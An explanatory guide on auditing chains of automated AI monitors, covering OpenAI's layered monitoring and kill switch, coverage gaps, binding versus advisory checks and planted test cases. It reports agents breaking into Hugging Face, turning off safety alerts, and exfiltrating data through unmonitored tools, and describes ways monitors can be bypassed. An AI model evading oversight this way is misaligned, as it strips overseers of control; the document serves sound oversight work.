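# How to test whether a chain of automated AI monitors is anchored to enforceable human control

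## What a chain of AI monitors is and what would anchor it

Companies that build advanced AI systems increasingly use other AI systems to watch them. A *monitor* is any automated component that examines an AI system's activity and reports on it. Its report on a case, such as "violation" or "no violation", is its *verdict*. Some monitors receive, check or validate the verdicts of other monitors, forming a *chain of monitors*. Anyone who relies on such a chain has reason to ask whether it ends in facts that somebody established without the chain's help and in people who can stop the system under watch, or just in another monitor.

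### A chain in use at OpenAI

In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described its chain of AI monitors. It had expanded the chain that summer, after its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the lowest layer consists of activation classifiers, which inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces. This layer is a *filter*, a monitor that uses little compute to screen all activity and passes on only what looks suspicious.

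The classifiers pass cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power as a case is escalated. They examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Each investigator acts as a *judge*, a language model that reads an output or a record and gives a verdict on it. If the verdict is a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages people on the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

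None of this helps with unmonitored activity. A chain's *coverage* is the share of relevant activity that passes through a monitor. OpenAI concedes that its earlier monitoring left out some training and other runs in which models used tools. Since August, it has required the new chain for models at least as capable as Sol in all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involve tools. It extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra, a stronger model that it thought might have critical hacking capabilities.

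OpenAI has since changed the structure. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) numbers the automated layers from 0 to 3 and puts a human response after them. Training runs of the most advanced models and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, now skip the classifiers and go straight to a model-based reviewer, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains. The August version is therefore out of date for those workloads, but its order of filter, judge and person still describes the general design.

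### Why chains grow, and the regress

The volume of AI output is an obvious reason to automate monitoring. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* estimates that about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many by 2025. Six hundred people could not read everything that current models write, let alone inspect it token by token. Speed is another reason, since an agent may finish a break-in before a human reader reaches the relevant line of the log.

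The chain's shape depends on how much computing power monitoring uses. Suppose a judge uses as much computing power as the model whose work it reads. Running the judge on everything doubles the total, while running it only on the 10% that a filter sends it adds 10%, plus whatever the filter uses. OpenAI says its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that outsiders cannot calculate the total from this figure, because the company did not say what share of all its computing it monitors. Filtering also makes monitoring less accurate, because a judge cannot catch a violation that the filter doesn't send it. Presumably this is why OpenAI now sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that its classifiers did not flag.

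OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues for multiple layers of protection because if one fails, others can still prevent harm or raise an alert. For monitors, this holds only to the extent that the layers fail on different cases. Two monitors built from the same model may well miss the same things, in which case the second adds expense and reassurance but little protection.

None of these reasons for adding a layer is a reason to stop adding more. If a company doubts its filter enough to put a judge above it, it has the same grounds for doubting the judge. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) argues more generally in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that infinite monitoring chains are inevitable whenever we don't know the correct answers to the questions experts decide and don't want to take the experts on trust.

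He gives two ways of getting into this position. One is an economic choice, where a company automates a process with language models and then wants to automate the supervision as well. The other is ignorance, where people try to supervise systems smarter than they are, or tasks that they cannot understand. A company that automated its supervision to save money can still pay people to find the correct answers, at least for a sample of cases. That doesn't work when the problem is ignorance, because nobody is able to find the correct answers. Much of what OpenAI's investigators look for seems to belong to the economic kind, because people can find out with enough effort whether an agent reached a forbidden server. Judging whether a model's subtle research result is an honest attempt or sabotage may be closer to the other kind.

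Corrada-Emmanuel's remedy is an alarm that uses disagreements between judges and needs no answer key, but he cautions that no such logic can show that judges who agree are right.

### Hurwicz's answer

The regress is much older than language models. Leonid Hurwicz, who shared a Nobel prize in economics for work on designing the rules of institutions, made it the subject of his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007). The lecture starts from the Roman satirist Juvenal, who doubted that anyone could trust the guards a husband sets over his wife. A second level of guards could watch the first, but they would need guards too, and Hurwicz notes that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Having each guardian watch several others does not obviously help, because the capacity for guarding may run out.

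He defines successful enforcement by separating the legal game, which contains only the moves the rules allow, from the true game, which contains every feasible move, including illegal ones. Enforcement succeeds when the outcomes of the true game make illegal moves less attractive than legal ones. He rejects the claim that a Nash equilibrium (a state in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy) enforces itself, because the claim compares only legal moves, and a player may still profit from an illegal one. A company's diagram of its monitoring layers has the same limitation. It shows the legal game, in which the agent acts, the filter flags and the judge reviews, but it leaves out illegal moves such as tampering with the filter.

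Hurwicz replies to Juvenal that the regress is possible but not inevitable, and he supports this mostly with examples of where it stops. Some enforcement needs no guard, such as devices in car parks that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Some guardians, whom he calls intervenors, sympathise with the rules and have the power to discourage misconduct below them. Voters can remove elected supervisors, which gives even self-interested ones a motive to do their job. He also describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage further up. Higher judicial officials ended this with a sting operation, apparently because doing so helped their careers. He does not claim that any of these checks always works, and he gives Prohibition as an example of a rule that nobody ever effectively enforced.

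One of his examples closely resembles a chain of AI monitors. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. He says the ring succeeds if watching produces truthful behaviour. It is uncertain whether watching makes AI monitors truthful, so closing the chain into a ring does not establish that the monitoring works.

His arguments from self-interest do not transfer easily either. A judge model has no career to protect. Its developers can retrain or replace it, but only after they learn that its verdicts were wrong. The human examples also depend on such knowledge. Voters have to find out that the official is corrupt before they can remove him, and a sting works because the investigators know in advance what an honest guardian would do. The officials behind the sting also had the power to arrest people, and neither the knowledge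 nor the power would have stopped the bribes on its own. The counterpart of a sting for a chain of monitors is a *known test case*, which is a harmless case with a known correct verdict, planted to see what the chain does with it.

### The link to the facts and the link to enforcement

A chain of monitors needs the same two things. The *link to the facts* is a check of its verdicts against something established without the chain. Either a blind human label, which is the judgement of a person who has not seen the verdict, or an external record, such as a log from a network that the monitored system cannot alter, is enough. The *link to enforcement* is a path by which an adverse verdict leads to a stop or other consequence that people have the power to impose. That path runs to an *enforcement point*, where someone or something can physically or legally stop the action, such as a job scheduler,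 a service that issues credentials, or a regulator's order.

An *advisory* verdict goes into a record or report and has no further effect by itself, while a *binding* verdict blocks the action unless someone authorised lifts the block.

A hypothetical company lets coding agents work overnight and uses a chain of AI monitors to flag sessions where an agent entered systems outside its assignment. The chain is linked to human judgment because each week two engineers who have not seen its verdicts label a random sample of sessions. They find that it catches nine in ten violations. The chain is also linked to enforcement. When it flags a session, the credential service revokes the agent's keys, and only the duty officer can restore them.

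The engineers and their labels could stay in place while the verdicts go to a dashboard. If the team that runs the agents has a deadline and no duty to check that dashboard, the judges will be as accurate as before, but the company will get a reliable record of break-ins it did not stop.

If the chain instead keeps the credential service but drops the engineers, the keys still disappear within seconds of every adverse verdict, so a demonstration of the stop looks excellent. But nobody has checked the verdicts, and the judge could be flagging every session that contains the word "exploit" while missing agents that quietly copy data. The stop would then cut off the wrong sessions, and after some weeks the duty officer would probably restore keys without reading the reason.

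The company could also have neither link. One judge scores the sessions, another scores the first judge's reasoning, and a summary with a high confidence figure goes into an archive. This version is the cheapest to run, and it may look the most thorough on paper because it has the most layers.

A chain is *anchored* when it has both links, each link works at a measured rate and within a stated time, and no automated layer can cancel the consequence. The rates multiply, so if a chain catches 90% of violations and the stop takes effect in 80% of those, 72% of violations end in a stop. The stated time matters because a correct verdict and a working stop do little good if the agent has already taken the data.

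Real systems can fall between these cases. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account, reports that on sensitive workloads, OpenAI's highest automated layer compares an agent's transcript with network logs and other telemetry before it alerts a person. Network logs are a good source of facts because they do not depend on what the agent wrote about itself. But an automated layer does the comparing, so the link to the facts is only partial. It becomes complete when somebody outside the chain checks how often that layer reads the logs correctly.

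### What 95% agreement leaves open

The layers of a chain can agree on most sessions without agreeing on a single violation. Companies may still be tempted to report how well the layers agree, because they can measure agreement without human labels. Suppose a chain has four layers, which are a filter, a judge, a second judge that checks the first, and a validator on top. For simplicity, all four return a verdict on each of 1,000 sessions. Each layer marks 25 sessions as violations, and no two layers mark the same session. Neighbouring layers then differ on 50 sessions (the 25 that each marked) and agree on the other 950, so the company can truthfully report 95% agreement at every step.

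Suppose 25 of the sessions really were violations. If they are the 25 that the validator marked, the validator made no errors. If they are 25 that no layer marked, the chain has caught no violations and all 100 of its flags are false alarms. The verdicts and the agreement between them are the same in both cases. In the second case, the validator is still 95% accurate, because its only errors are its 25 false alarms and the 25 violations it missed.

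The example is contrived, because real judges would usually mark some of the same sessions. But more overlap would not show that the layers are catching real violations. If all four layers marked the same 25 sessions, agreement would rise to 100%, but the real violations could still be in other sessions. High agreement is also easy to reach when violations are rare. If one layer marks 25 of the 1,000 sessions, a broken neighbour that never marks anything would still agree with it on the other 975.

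Agreement of 95% at each step also doesn't mean 95% agreement from bottom to top. Four layers have three steps between them, and if the disagreements at each step fall on different sessions, the filter and the validator could differ on as many as 150. Each disagreement shows that one of the two layers is wrong about that session, but agreement doesn't show whether the layers' verdicts match the facts. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether the verdicts are enforced, because it would be the same whether the validator's flags go to a job scheduler that kills the session or to a folder that nobody opens.

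### Whether an automatic stop is human control

In OpenAI's August design, people do the pausing, but the system the company announced in November doesn't require them to. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Every job gets an identifier, and whenever it requests output, the engine that runs the model first checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. A stop order marks the identifier as stopped, and the engine then refuses further requests. The order can come from a person or from a monitoring system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026). A monitor can therefore now stop a job with no human decision about that particular job, which leaves open whether people still impose the consequence.

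One view is that a stop triggered automatically by a monitor's verdict does not anchor the chain to human control, and that a person must decide each case. Monitors misread context. For example, an agent that attacks a server may be following instructions for a security test. Unlike a classifier, a person can also be held accountable for the decision. An automatic stop also gives power to the monitor, whose reliability was the original concern. Anyone who can fool the monitor can halt legitimate work or keep it from flagging harmful activity.

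The other view is that people are in control if they set the rule, can inspect it and can change it, so long as the stopping mechanism stays outside the chain. Hurwicz's tyre-slashing device illustrates this. Nobody stands at the exit, but the owner still seems to control the car park. Those who insist on a person for each case also tend to understate the risk that the agent may keep working while that person is asleep or has 200 other alerts open.

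The second view seems right about stopping, except that inspecting the stopping rule isn't always enough. A driver can see what sets off the device at the exit. A rule such as "halt the job when the judge reports a violation" is just as short, but nobody can tell from reading it which jobs it will halt, because that depends on how the judge behaves. People inspecting the rule also need to know how often the judge misses violations and how often it reports false ones. They need the link to the facts to find this out, so an automatic stop makes that link more important.

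The condition about staying outside the chain matters in practice. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports OpenAI's October disclosure that its agents had weakened and turned off alerts for an internal monitoring system while working on two coding tasks. A stop that depended on those alerts would have failed when the agents turned them off.

Control Room partly meets the condition. It acts where the models run and does not rely on the code of each research job, which researchers change constantly. If the service goes down, the engines refuse all requests. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes both features. An auditor would still want to know whether any AI agent can edit the service's code and who can restart a stopped job. There is little public evidence so far on how it performs. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for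 Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has released no independent test results and no count of how often the system has stopped a job or how many of those stops were mistakes.

People can restart a training run that was halted by mistake, usually after losing some hours and some money, but a run released by mistake may do harm that nobody can undo. A rule-driven stop can therefore count as human control, while a rule-driven release should not, because it would let an automated layer cancel the consequence. In an arrangement OpenAI describes in a post on models that work for long stretches, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who examines it and may let the work continue. The argument for rule-driven stops is weaker where stopping is dangerous, such as when a system is running hospital equipment, and the case for a human decision each time is much stronger there.

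A chain's *default on silence* is what happens to flagged activity when no human answers the alert in time. Even a design that leaves every decision to a person has such a default. If the activity stops, the person's absence does no more harm than a false alarm would. If it continues, an agent can escape the human veto by acting when nobody is looking at the alerts.

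## Tracing each verdict to the action it can force

An auditor can find out whether a chain of monitors is able to work at all before measuring how often it works. This requires a diagram of the chain and access to its systems' permission lists, but no experiment.

### Drawing the graph

The drawing is a directed graph of the agents, the monitors, the people who receive alerts and the enforcement points. An arrow runs from one to another when the output of the first can change what happens at the second. For each monitor, the auditor records its input, who or what receives its verdict, whether the verdict is advisory or binding, who may override it, and which enforcement point it reaches.

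Take the hypothetical company that lets coding agents work overnight. Suppose it has kept its credential service and its duty officer, and has added monitors over the past year as problems came up. Its record might look like this:

| Monitor | Input | Recipient of the verdict | Advisory or binding | Who may override it | Enforcement point reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command filter | Every command, as it runs | Session judge | Advisory | Session judge | Credential service, through the session judge |
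| Session judge | Full record of each flagged session | Credential service and duty officer | Binding | Duty officer, triage model | Credential service |
| Second judge | The session judge's written reasons | Session judge | Advisory | Session judge | None of its own |
| Triage model | Alerts on their way to the duty officer | Credential service | Binding, but only to restore keys | Duty officer | Credential service, to lift stops |
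| Traffic monitor | Outgoing network traffic | Log file | Advisory | Nobody needs to | None |
| Self-check | The agent's own plan | The agent | Binding on paper | The agent | None outside the agent |

The auditor then follows the arrows forward from each monitor. A path counts only if every arrow on it works automatically or puts a duty on a named person. The session judge has a short path, because its adverse verdict makes the credential service revoke the agent's keys. The command filter's verdicts are advisory, but it also has a path, because the session judge must review whatever it flags and the session judge's verdict is binding. An advisory verdict is therefore not a defect if something further along the path has to act on it.

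The traffic monitor's verdicts cannot force any action because its reports go to a log file that nobody has a duty to read. The verdicts are therefore unanchored, however accurate they are.

Company diagrams are a poor source for the graph's arrows because they tend to show what the designers intended. Starting at the enforcement points and working backwards is usually better. The credential service, for example, has one list of accounts that can revoke keys and another of accounts that can restore them. Reading such lists is quick because a company normally has fewer enforcement points than monitors, and it reveals accounts that the diagram leaves out. People outside the company who can legally order a stop also belong on the graph, although what they can compel is a separate question.

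Two further steps test how fragile the paths are. First, the auditor erases every arrow that an automated component can cancel or switch off, and checks which monitors still reach an enforcement point. This step matters because OpenAI's agents turned off monitoring alerts. Then the auditor removes the remaining points one at a time. If removing one cuts every path, the whole chain depends on it. Here that point is the credential service, but an agent that has found an old password in a file may not need the keys the service issued. None of this shows how often a path works; measuring that requires known test cases.

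### Paths that only look anchored

The second judge's only arrow on the graph runs back to the session judge, so it has an effect only when the session judge changes its verdict, even though it would look like an extra layer of review on a slide. The two judges form a small version of Hurwicz's ring of guards. Such a loop can be tested by checking what happens when the two disagree. If the second judge reports a violation, the session judge rejects the report and nothing else follows, then the second judge has no path of its own to an action. Sending disagreements to the duty officer would give it one.

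The triage model is more dangerous because it undoes stops that work. Presumably the duty officer was getting too many alerts, so the company let a model restore the keys whenever an alert looked false. Every stop now lasts only until that model judges the alert false. An auditor who traces the path from the session judge to the credential service will miss the triage model unless they also ask who can lift a stop. The company could keep the model for sorting alerts but remove its permission to restore keys. Even a plain job scheduler can cause the same problem if it treats a stopped session as a crash and restarts it with new keys.

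A monitor like the one on network traffic may have begun in report-only mode for a good reason. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) recommends starting every new rule this way. The company logs what the rule would have done and compares it with a representative sample of agent sessions before letting the rule block anything. Otherwise a badly written rule could halt legitimate work by every agent at once. But if nobody ends the trial, the lapse is easy to miss, because a monitor in report-only mode produces reports and charts just like one that can block actions. The auditor should ask when each such monitor entered the mode and who has to decide when it leaves, because if nobody has to, it will most likely stay there.

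The self-check fails because the agent itself has to carry out the stop. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent chooses whether to call the checker, from enforced compliance, where the checker stands between the agent and its tools. They point out that an agent able to write code can in principle write code that bypasses its own guardrails. A written instruction such as "never email customer data without approval" is weaker still, because it makes the forbidden email less likely but can't block it if the agent tries to send it.

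It can be hard to tell voluntary compliance from enforcement in a real product. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of the policy engine from Kyvvu, where Kaptein and Khan work, and describe agents that call the engine before each step. This counts as enforcement if the software around the agent makes the call, because the agent then cannot skip it. If the agent's own code makes the call, compliance is voluntary by the paper's definition. An auditor can find out which is the case by disabling the call on a harmless test job and checking whether the action still goes through.

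### Checking before an action and checking afterwards

A binding verdict may still come too late, so the graph should also note when each monitor runs. In a check beforehand, an outside component intercepts the agent's proposed action, which goes ahead only if it passes. A check afterwards uses logs of completed steps, so it can raise an alert or keep the agent from starting its next task, but it cannot prevent the step it examined. Kaptein and colleagues rank checking beforehand strictly higher. They treat checking afterwards as a fallback for companies that cannot intercept actions, for example because they use an outside agent service that supplies only logs.

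One of their examples is an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Neither step necessarily breaks a rule on its own. Ordinary access control does little to prevent this, because an agent with permission to do both can do them in the harmful order. A check before the email is sent can stop it if the check considers the earlier read, but a check afterward can only report the loss.

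The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because a check after one step may still come before the next. A monitor that examines the database read at once could stop the email. The length of the delay matters because it determines how many actions the agent can complete before it is stopped. For example, an agent that acts every ten seconds completes 180 actions in the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August design gives its staff, and three in the 35 seconds that Control Room needs after a decision to intervene. Some delays are much longer. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, mention an agent inside Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

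A late verdict is still useful when people can undo the damage. If an agent slips a faulty change into code that the company will release on Friday, catching it on Wednesday prevents nearly all of the harm. But a late verdict can't bring back data that has already reached a stranger's server.

Running a low-compute filter before a judge that needs more computing also affects when the judge's verdict arrives. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used this arrangement to cut the extra computing that its safety classifiers need from 23% to about 1%. An auditor should ask whether a flagged action waits for the judge's analysis. If it waits, both checks come before the action; otherwise only the filter does, and the better judge reviews the action afterwards.

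Kaptein and colleagues also set out how a check beforehand could reach its decision. Each rule gives the proposed action a score π between 0 and 1, the probability that the action would break the rule given the agent, its earlier steps and a record that all the agents share. The engine combines the scores of all the rules as

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₖ),

and compares v with thresholds that the company chooses. Twenty rules that each give a score of 5% produce a combined score of 64%, so an action can trip the threshold although no single rule objects much to it. The authors acknowledge this. They say less about the assumption behind the formula, which yields the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent. Twenty rules about the same email are unlikely to be. In Kyvvu's product, moreover, the scores express how serious a concern is, and nobody has yet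 calibrated them against actual violation rates. A threshold of 0.6 in such a system is a setting that people can adjust, but it doesn't mean that six in ten blocked actions were violations.

The engine then passes, steers or blocks the action. "Steer" needs to be split on the graph because it covers both binding outcomes, such as pausing until a human approves, and advisory ones, such as adding a hint to the agent's instructions and letting the agent continue.

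Checking actions before they run can miss some of them, whatever the threshold. An agent may write a script and run it as a single step, so the engine examines one action even if the script performs a hundred. The agent may also bypass the engine by calling a tool directly. Kaptein and colleagues therefore describe complete interception as "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant". Their paper is a conceptual proposal without experiments, so it explains why the position of a check matters but cannot show how much difference it makes.

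### What changes when the same checks become binding

At least one controlled comparison of binding and advisory checks exists, in software repair. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EVIACT*, built an agent that fixes bugs in stages, with checks between them. One check narrows the search to a few suspicious pieces of code. The next rejects any fix that does not apply cleanly or compile, and another requires the tests that reproduce the bug to pass before the full test suite runs. In the binding version, a failed check keeps the next stage from starting. The advisory version runs every check and tells the agent the result, but never blocks it.

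Both versions used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. The agent solved 81.0% of the tasks with binding checks and 72.7% with advisory checks, a difference of 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 11.1). The binding version also cost less, about $0.01 per task compared with $0.034.

With no checks, the agent solved about 68.3%. Telling it the check results added about 4.4 points, and making them binding added another 8.3. About two-thirds of the benefit came from enforcement, even though the agent had every reason to follow the advice.

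This is only indirect evidence about safety. The agent in the experiment was trying to produce a working fix, and the checks served the same goal. An agent trying to get round a restriction would have more reason to ignore advice, which suggests that enforcement might matter more for safety. But it would also have a reason to attack the check itself, which the experiment didn't test. The blocking in *EVIACT* stopped bad work and also sent the agent back to an earlier stage to try again, so part of the gain may come from better guidance, which a monitor that revokes an agent's keys doesn't offer.

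The checks were also unusually clear-cut, since a compiler either accepts a program or rejects it, whereas a judge looking for sabotage has to interpret what it reads. Still, when two of the researchers examined 100 passing fixes from four collections of bugs, they found 12 that did not properly repair the bug. Binding checks also did worse than advisory ones on some tasks. Counting a task as solved when most runs solved it, 42 tasks were solved only with binding checks and 11 only with advisory ones. For those 11, blocking may have got in the way of a good fix.

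I think the modest lesson that carries over is that the same information can have quite different effects depending on whether anything has to happen because of it.

### Coverage and its published figures

Activity outside a chain's coverage produces no verdict to trace. To find such activity, the auditor redraws the graph starting from the agent, listing every way the agent can affect the world and checking whether a monitor covers each one.

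*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes the problem as a mismatch between what a system can do and what its governance covers. In its example, an agent can query a database, send email and browse the web, and a filter checks its outgoing email for sensitive information. The agent puts query results into a web address and opens it in the browser, which nobody monitors. The filter also looks for credit card numbers, which the agent cannot obtain. McCann calls such rules theatre. On the graph, no monitor connects to the browser, and the credit card rule is a monitor with nothing to examine.

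OpenAI said in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that the rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups. For agents inside OpenAI that ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, the research group METR put the share of traffic "eligible" for monitoring at somewhere between 75% and 94%, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, examined the system as it was up to and including 21 July, so the estimate leaves out the changes OpenAI was then making.

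The two figures can both be right because they have different denominators. Suppose coding made up four-fifths of all agent traffic, and OpenAI monitored 99.9% of the coding traffic and half of the rest. Total coverage would be about 90%. These proportions are invented, but they show how a company can report near-complete coverage of one kind of work while a tenth of its agents' activity goes unexamined. Traffic can also be "eligible" for monitoring without a monitor having examined it.

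A coverage figure also leaves out what the monitors can do. In March, OpenAI sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes, so most of that 99.9% was presumably checked only afterwards. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish measurements of their ability to oversee agents' actions and to intervene in them. Measuring both is more useful than measuring coverage alone, because a company could examine all of its traffic and still be unable to stop any of it.

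### Whether a 1% gap compounds

McCann argues that even 99% coverage is inadequate for agents. If each action has a 1% chance of falling outside the monitoring, and the actions are independent, the chance that at least one of n actions goes unmonitored is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 actions and 99.996% for 1,000. Raising coverage to 99.9% lowers the chance to about 10% for 100 actions, but it still reaches 63% at around 1,000.

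The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on the strong assumption that gaps in monitoring are independent. If 1,000 tasks have 100 actions each and 99% of the actions are monitored, 1,000 actions are unmonitored. If these are spread at random, about 634 tasks contain at least one. If they all come from a few local set-ups that the monitoring doesn't reach, they fill ten whole tasks, and the other 990 have no gap. If every task makes one call through an unmonitored tool, all 1,000 have a gap. So 99% coverage can leave gaps in anywhere from 1% to 100% of tasks, and 63% is the figure for random gaps.

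But clustering can also make it easier to miss an entire break-in. Suppose a break-in takes ten actions. With random gaps, the chance that all ten go unmonitored is 0.01¹⁰, which is practically zero, so a monitor could examine at least part of the break-in. With the gaps gathered in ten whole tasks, one break-in in a hundred would be invisible, if break-ins were equally likely in every task. They may not be, because an agent that discovers the unmonitored browser in McCann's example can use it every time. The average share of unmonitored actions would then be a poor measure of the risk.

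Only some unmonitored actions are violations. If one action in 1,000 is a violation, whether or not a monitor covers it, a task of 100 actions has about a 0.1% chance of containing an unmonitored violation, far below the 63% chance of containing an unmonitored action. A company that runs millions of tasks would still have many unmonitored violations.

McCann, who works for the company Mashin, wants to remove the gap by design. Programs would only describe proposed actions, and a single boundary would perform or refuse each one, so no action could avoid the check. He concedes that this requires rebuilding most existing agent systems and that the boundary would enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one. Srikumar and Nguyen raise a related difficulty with relying on built-in limits, since people have to predict the failures these limits should prevent, while monitoring exists for the failures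 they did not predict.

The two approaches can work together, because McCann's boundary gives every action a point where it can be stopped, and a monitor can help decide which actions to stop. Where a company has no such boundary, what is left uncovered matters more than how much. An auditor who receives a coverage figure should ask for a list of the uncovered tools, set-ups and kinds of work, and find out whether an agent can choose to work there.

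## Sending known test cases through the whole chain

The graph shows which verdicts can force an action, but a path on a permission list may still fail when somebody needs it. To find out how often it works, the auditor plants known test cases and checks at the enforcement point whether a stop followed and how long it took. The chain's own dashboard doesn't count as evidence, because it is part of the system under test.

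### How to plant a case

In the earlier example of the company with overnight coding agents, the auditor sets up a decoy server that no agent's assignment covers, fills it with invented customer records, and starts a session in which a scripted agent logs in and copies a file. The correct verdict is "violation" because the auditor wrote the session to contain one. If the chain misses the violation, no harm follows.

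The auditor should also plant sessions that contain no violation, because a chain that stopped every session would catch every planted break-in. In these harmless sessions, the same agent copies a similar file from a server it is allowed to use, and the chain should let the session finish.

People outside the team that runs the monitors should write the cases, since that team knows what its monitors catch and may drift towards writing cases they will pass. Airport security offers a model. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes covert tests in which the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has people try to carry fake bombs and other threat items through checkpoints. In the better of TSA's two programmes, specialists at headquarters build every item and hide it the same way each time. They pick airports at random, and they fix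 the rules for excluding data before testing begins so that nobody can drop inconvenient results later. An auditor of AI monitors can copy all of this, including the random choice of where to test. If every planted session runs on a set-up that the monitors cover, the auditor will learn nothing about the work they don't cover.

Hiding the test cases from the chain takes more care than writing them. A planted session needs an account name, a start time and a project like those of real sessions, and the list of cases must be stored where neither the monitors nor the agents can read it. TSA's headquarters testers tell an airport's security director about a test only immediately before it starts. They test several checkpoints at once and leave after the first round, because word spreads among the staff. AI monitors can learn about a case through shared memory or the company's retraining data,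 so the auditor should retire a case once it has appeared in either.

Small lapses in secrecy seem to inflate detection rates. TSA had local airport staff and headquarters staff run the same test scenarios, and GAO compared the results, which covered 12,000 tests in fiscal year 2017 and about 3,600 in the first half of 2018. On checkpoint tests, the local teams recorded higher detection rates in all three six-month periods, and the gap exceeded TSA's own limit for trustworthy data. (The rates are classified.) GAO's auditors saw some likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener said staff often knew about a test because officials hid the threat items in the same bag every time. Planted AI sessions that always come from the account "audit-test-3" would be similarly easy to recognize as tests.

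### Observing the stop and protecting real work

The dashboard may show a session as terminated because the order went out, even if the agent is still running. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) warns chemical plants about this mistake in its guidance on control systems. It recommends measuring the flow of cooling water instead of checking whether the pump has stopped, and measuring the torque on a stirrer instead of the speed of its shaft, because the shaft can keep turning after its blades have come off.

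For a chain of monitors, the equivalent of water flow is the agent's ability to act. Once a second, the scripted agent can send a harmless request to the auditor's server, using the keys that the credential service should revoke. The last request to arrive shows when the agent was stopped, to within about a second. If the harmless twin's requests stop arriving at the same moment, a crash or a network fault probably stopped both. The auditor should also keep checking for requests after the stop, perhaps for a day, because a scheduler or a triage model may restore the session. HSE advises that safety trips should not reset themselves without good justification.

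The result to report is the share of cases stopped within the time limit, because an average stopping time can hide the worst outcome. If nine sessions stop after 20 seconds and the tenth never stops, the average of the recorded times is still 20 seconds, since the tenth session has no stopping time to include.

Each planted session gets its own keys, issued by the same service in the same way as any others, so that revoking them doesn't interrupt real work. One person outside the chain should hold the list of test cases and have the authority to call off a response that spreads beyond the test, for example if the duty officer is about to shut down every agent or tell customers about a breach. After the test, somebody has to remove the decoy and confirm that the chain is back to normal. An exemption added for the test and then forgotten could leave the chain weaker than it was before the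 audit.

### What the rates multiply to

Suppose 95% of violations happen where a monitor covers them. The first judge flags 90% of those, a second judge confirms 80% of the flags, somebody acts in time on 70% of the confirmed alerts, and the stop works in 95% of the cases where somebody orders it. The share of violations that end in a stop is then

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.45.

For 1,000 violations, the losses look like this:

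| Stage | Rate | Lost at this stage | Still on course for a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor covers the activity | 95% | 50 | 950 |
| First judge flags it | 90% | 95 | 855 |
| Second judge confirms | 80% | 171 | 684 |
| Somebody acts in time | 70% | 205 | 479 |
| The stop works | 95% | 24 | 455 |

No stage in the table fails more than 30% of the time, but more than half of the violations get through the chain. Getting people to act in time on 90% of the alerts would raise the share of violations stopped from 45% to 58%. Improving the first judge from 90% to 99%, which might take a year of research, would raise it only to 50%.

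The second judge lowers the share of violations that end in a stop, which would be 57% without it if everything else stayed the same. Companies put a second judge in this position to remove false alarms, but it can also dismiss real violations, and it can't catch any that earlier stages missed.

The second judge may still be worth having, because removing it could change the other rates. Suppose the company has 100,000 monitored sessions a week, 20 of them with violations, and the first judge flags 18 of the 20 along with 1% of the harmless sessions. Without the second judge, the duty officer gets about 1,018 alerts a week. If the second judge dismisses 95% of the false alarms, the officer gets about 64 alerts, of which about 14 are real. The second judge passes on 80% of the flagged violations and the officer acts in time on 70% of those, so 56% lead to timely action. The second judge therefore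 helps if an officer with 1,018 alerts would act in time on fewer than 56% of the real ones. That seems quite possible, but the company has to measure it. The company could also let the first judge's verdict pause the session immediately and give the second judge's opinion to the person who decides whether to resume. The second judge then couldn't stop a flagged violation from being paused, but the company would have to accept about a thousand needless pauses a week.

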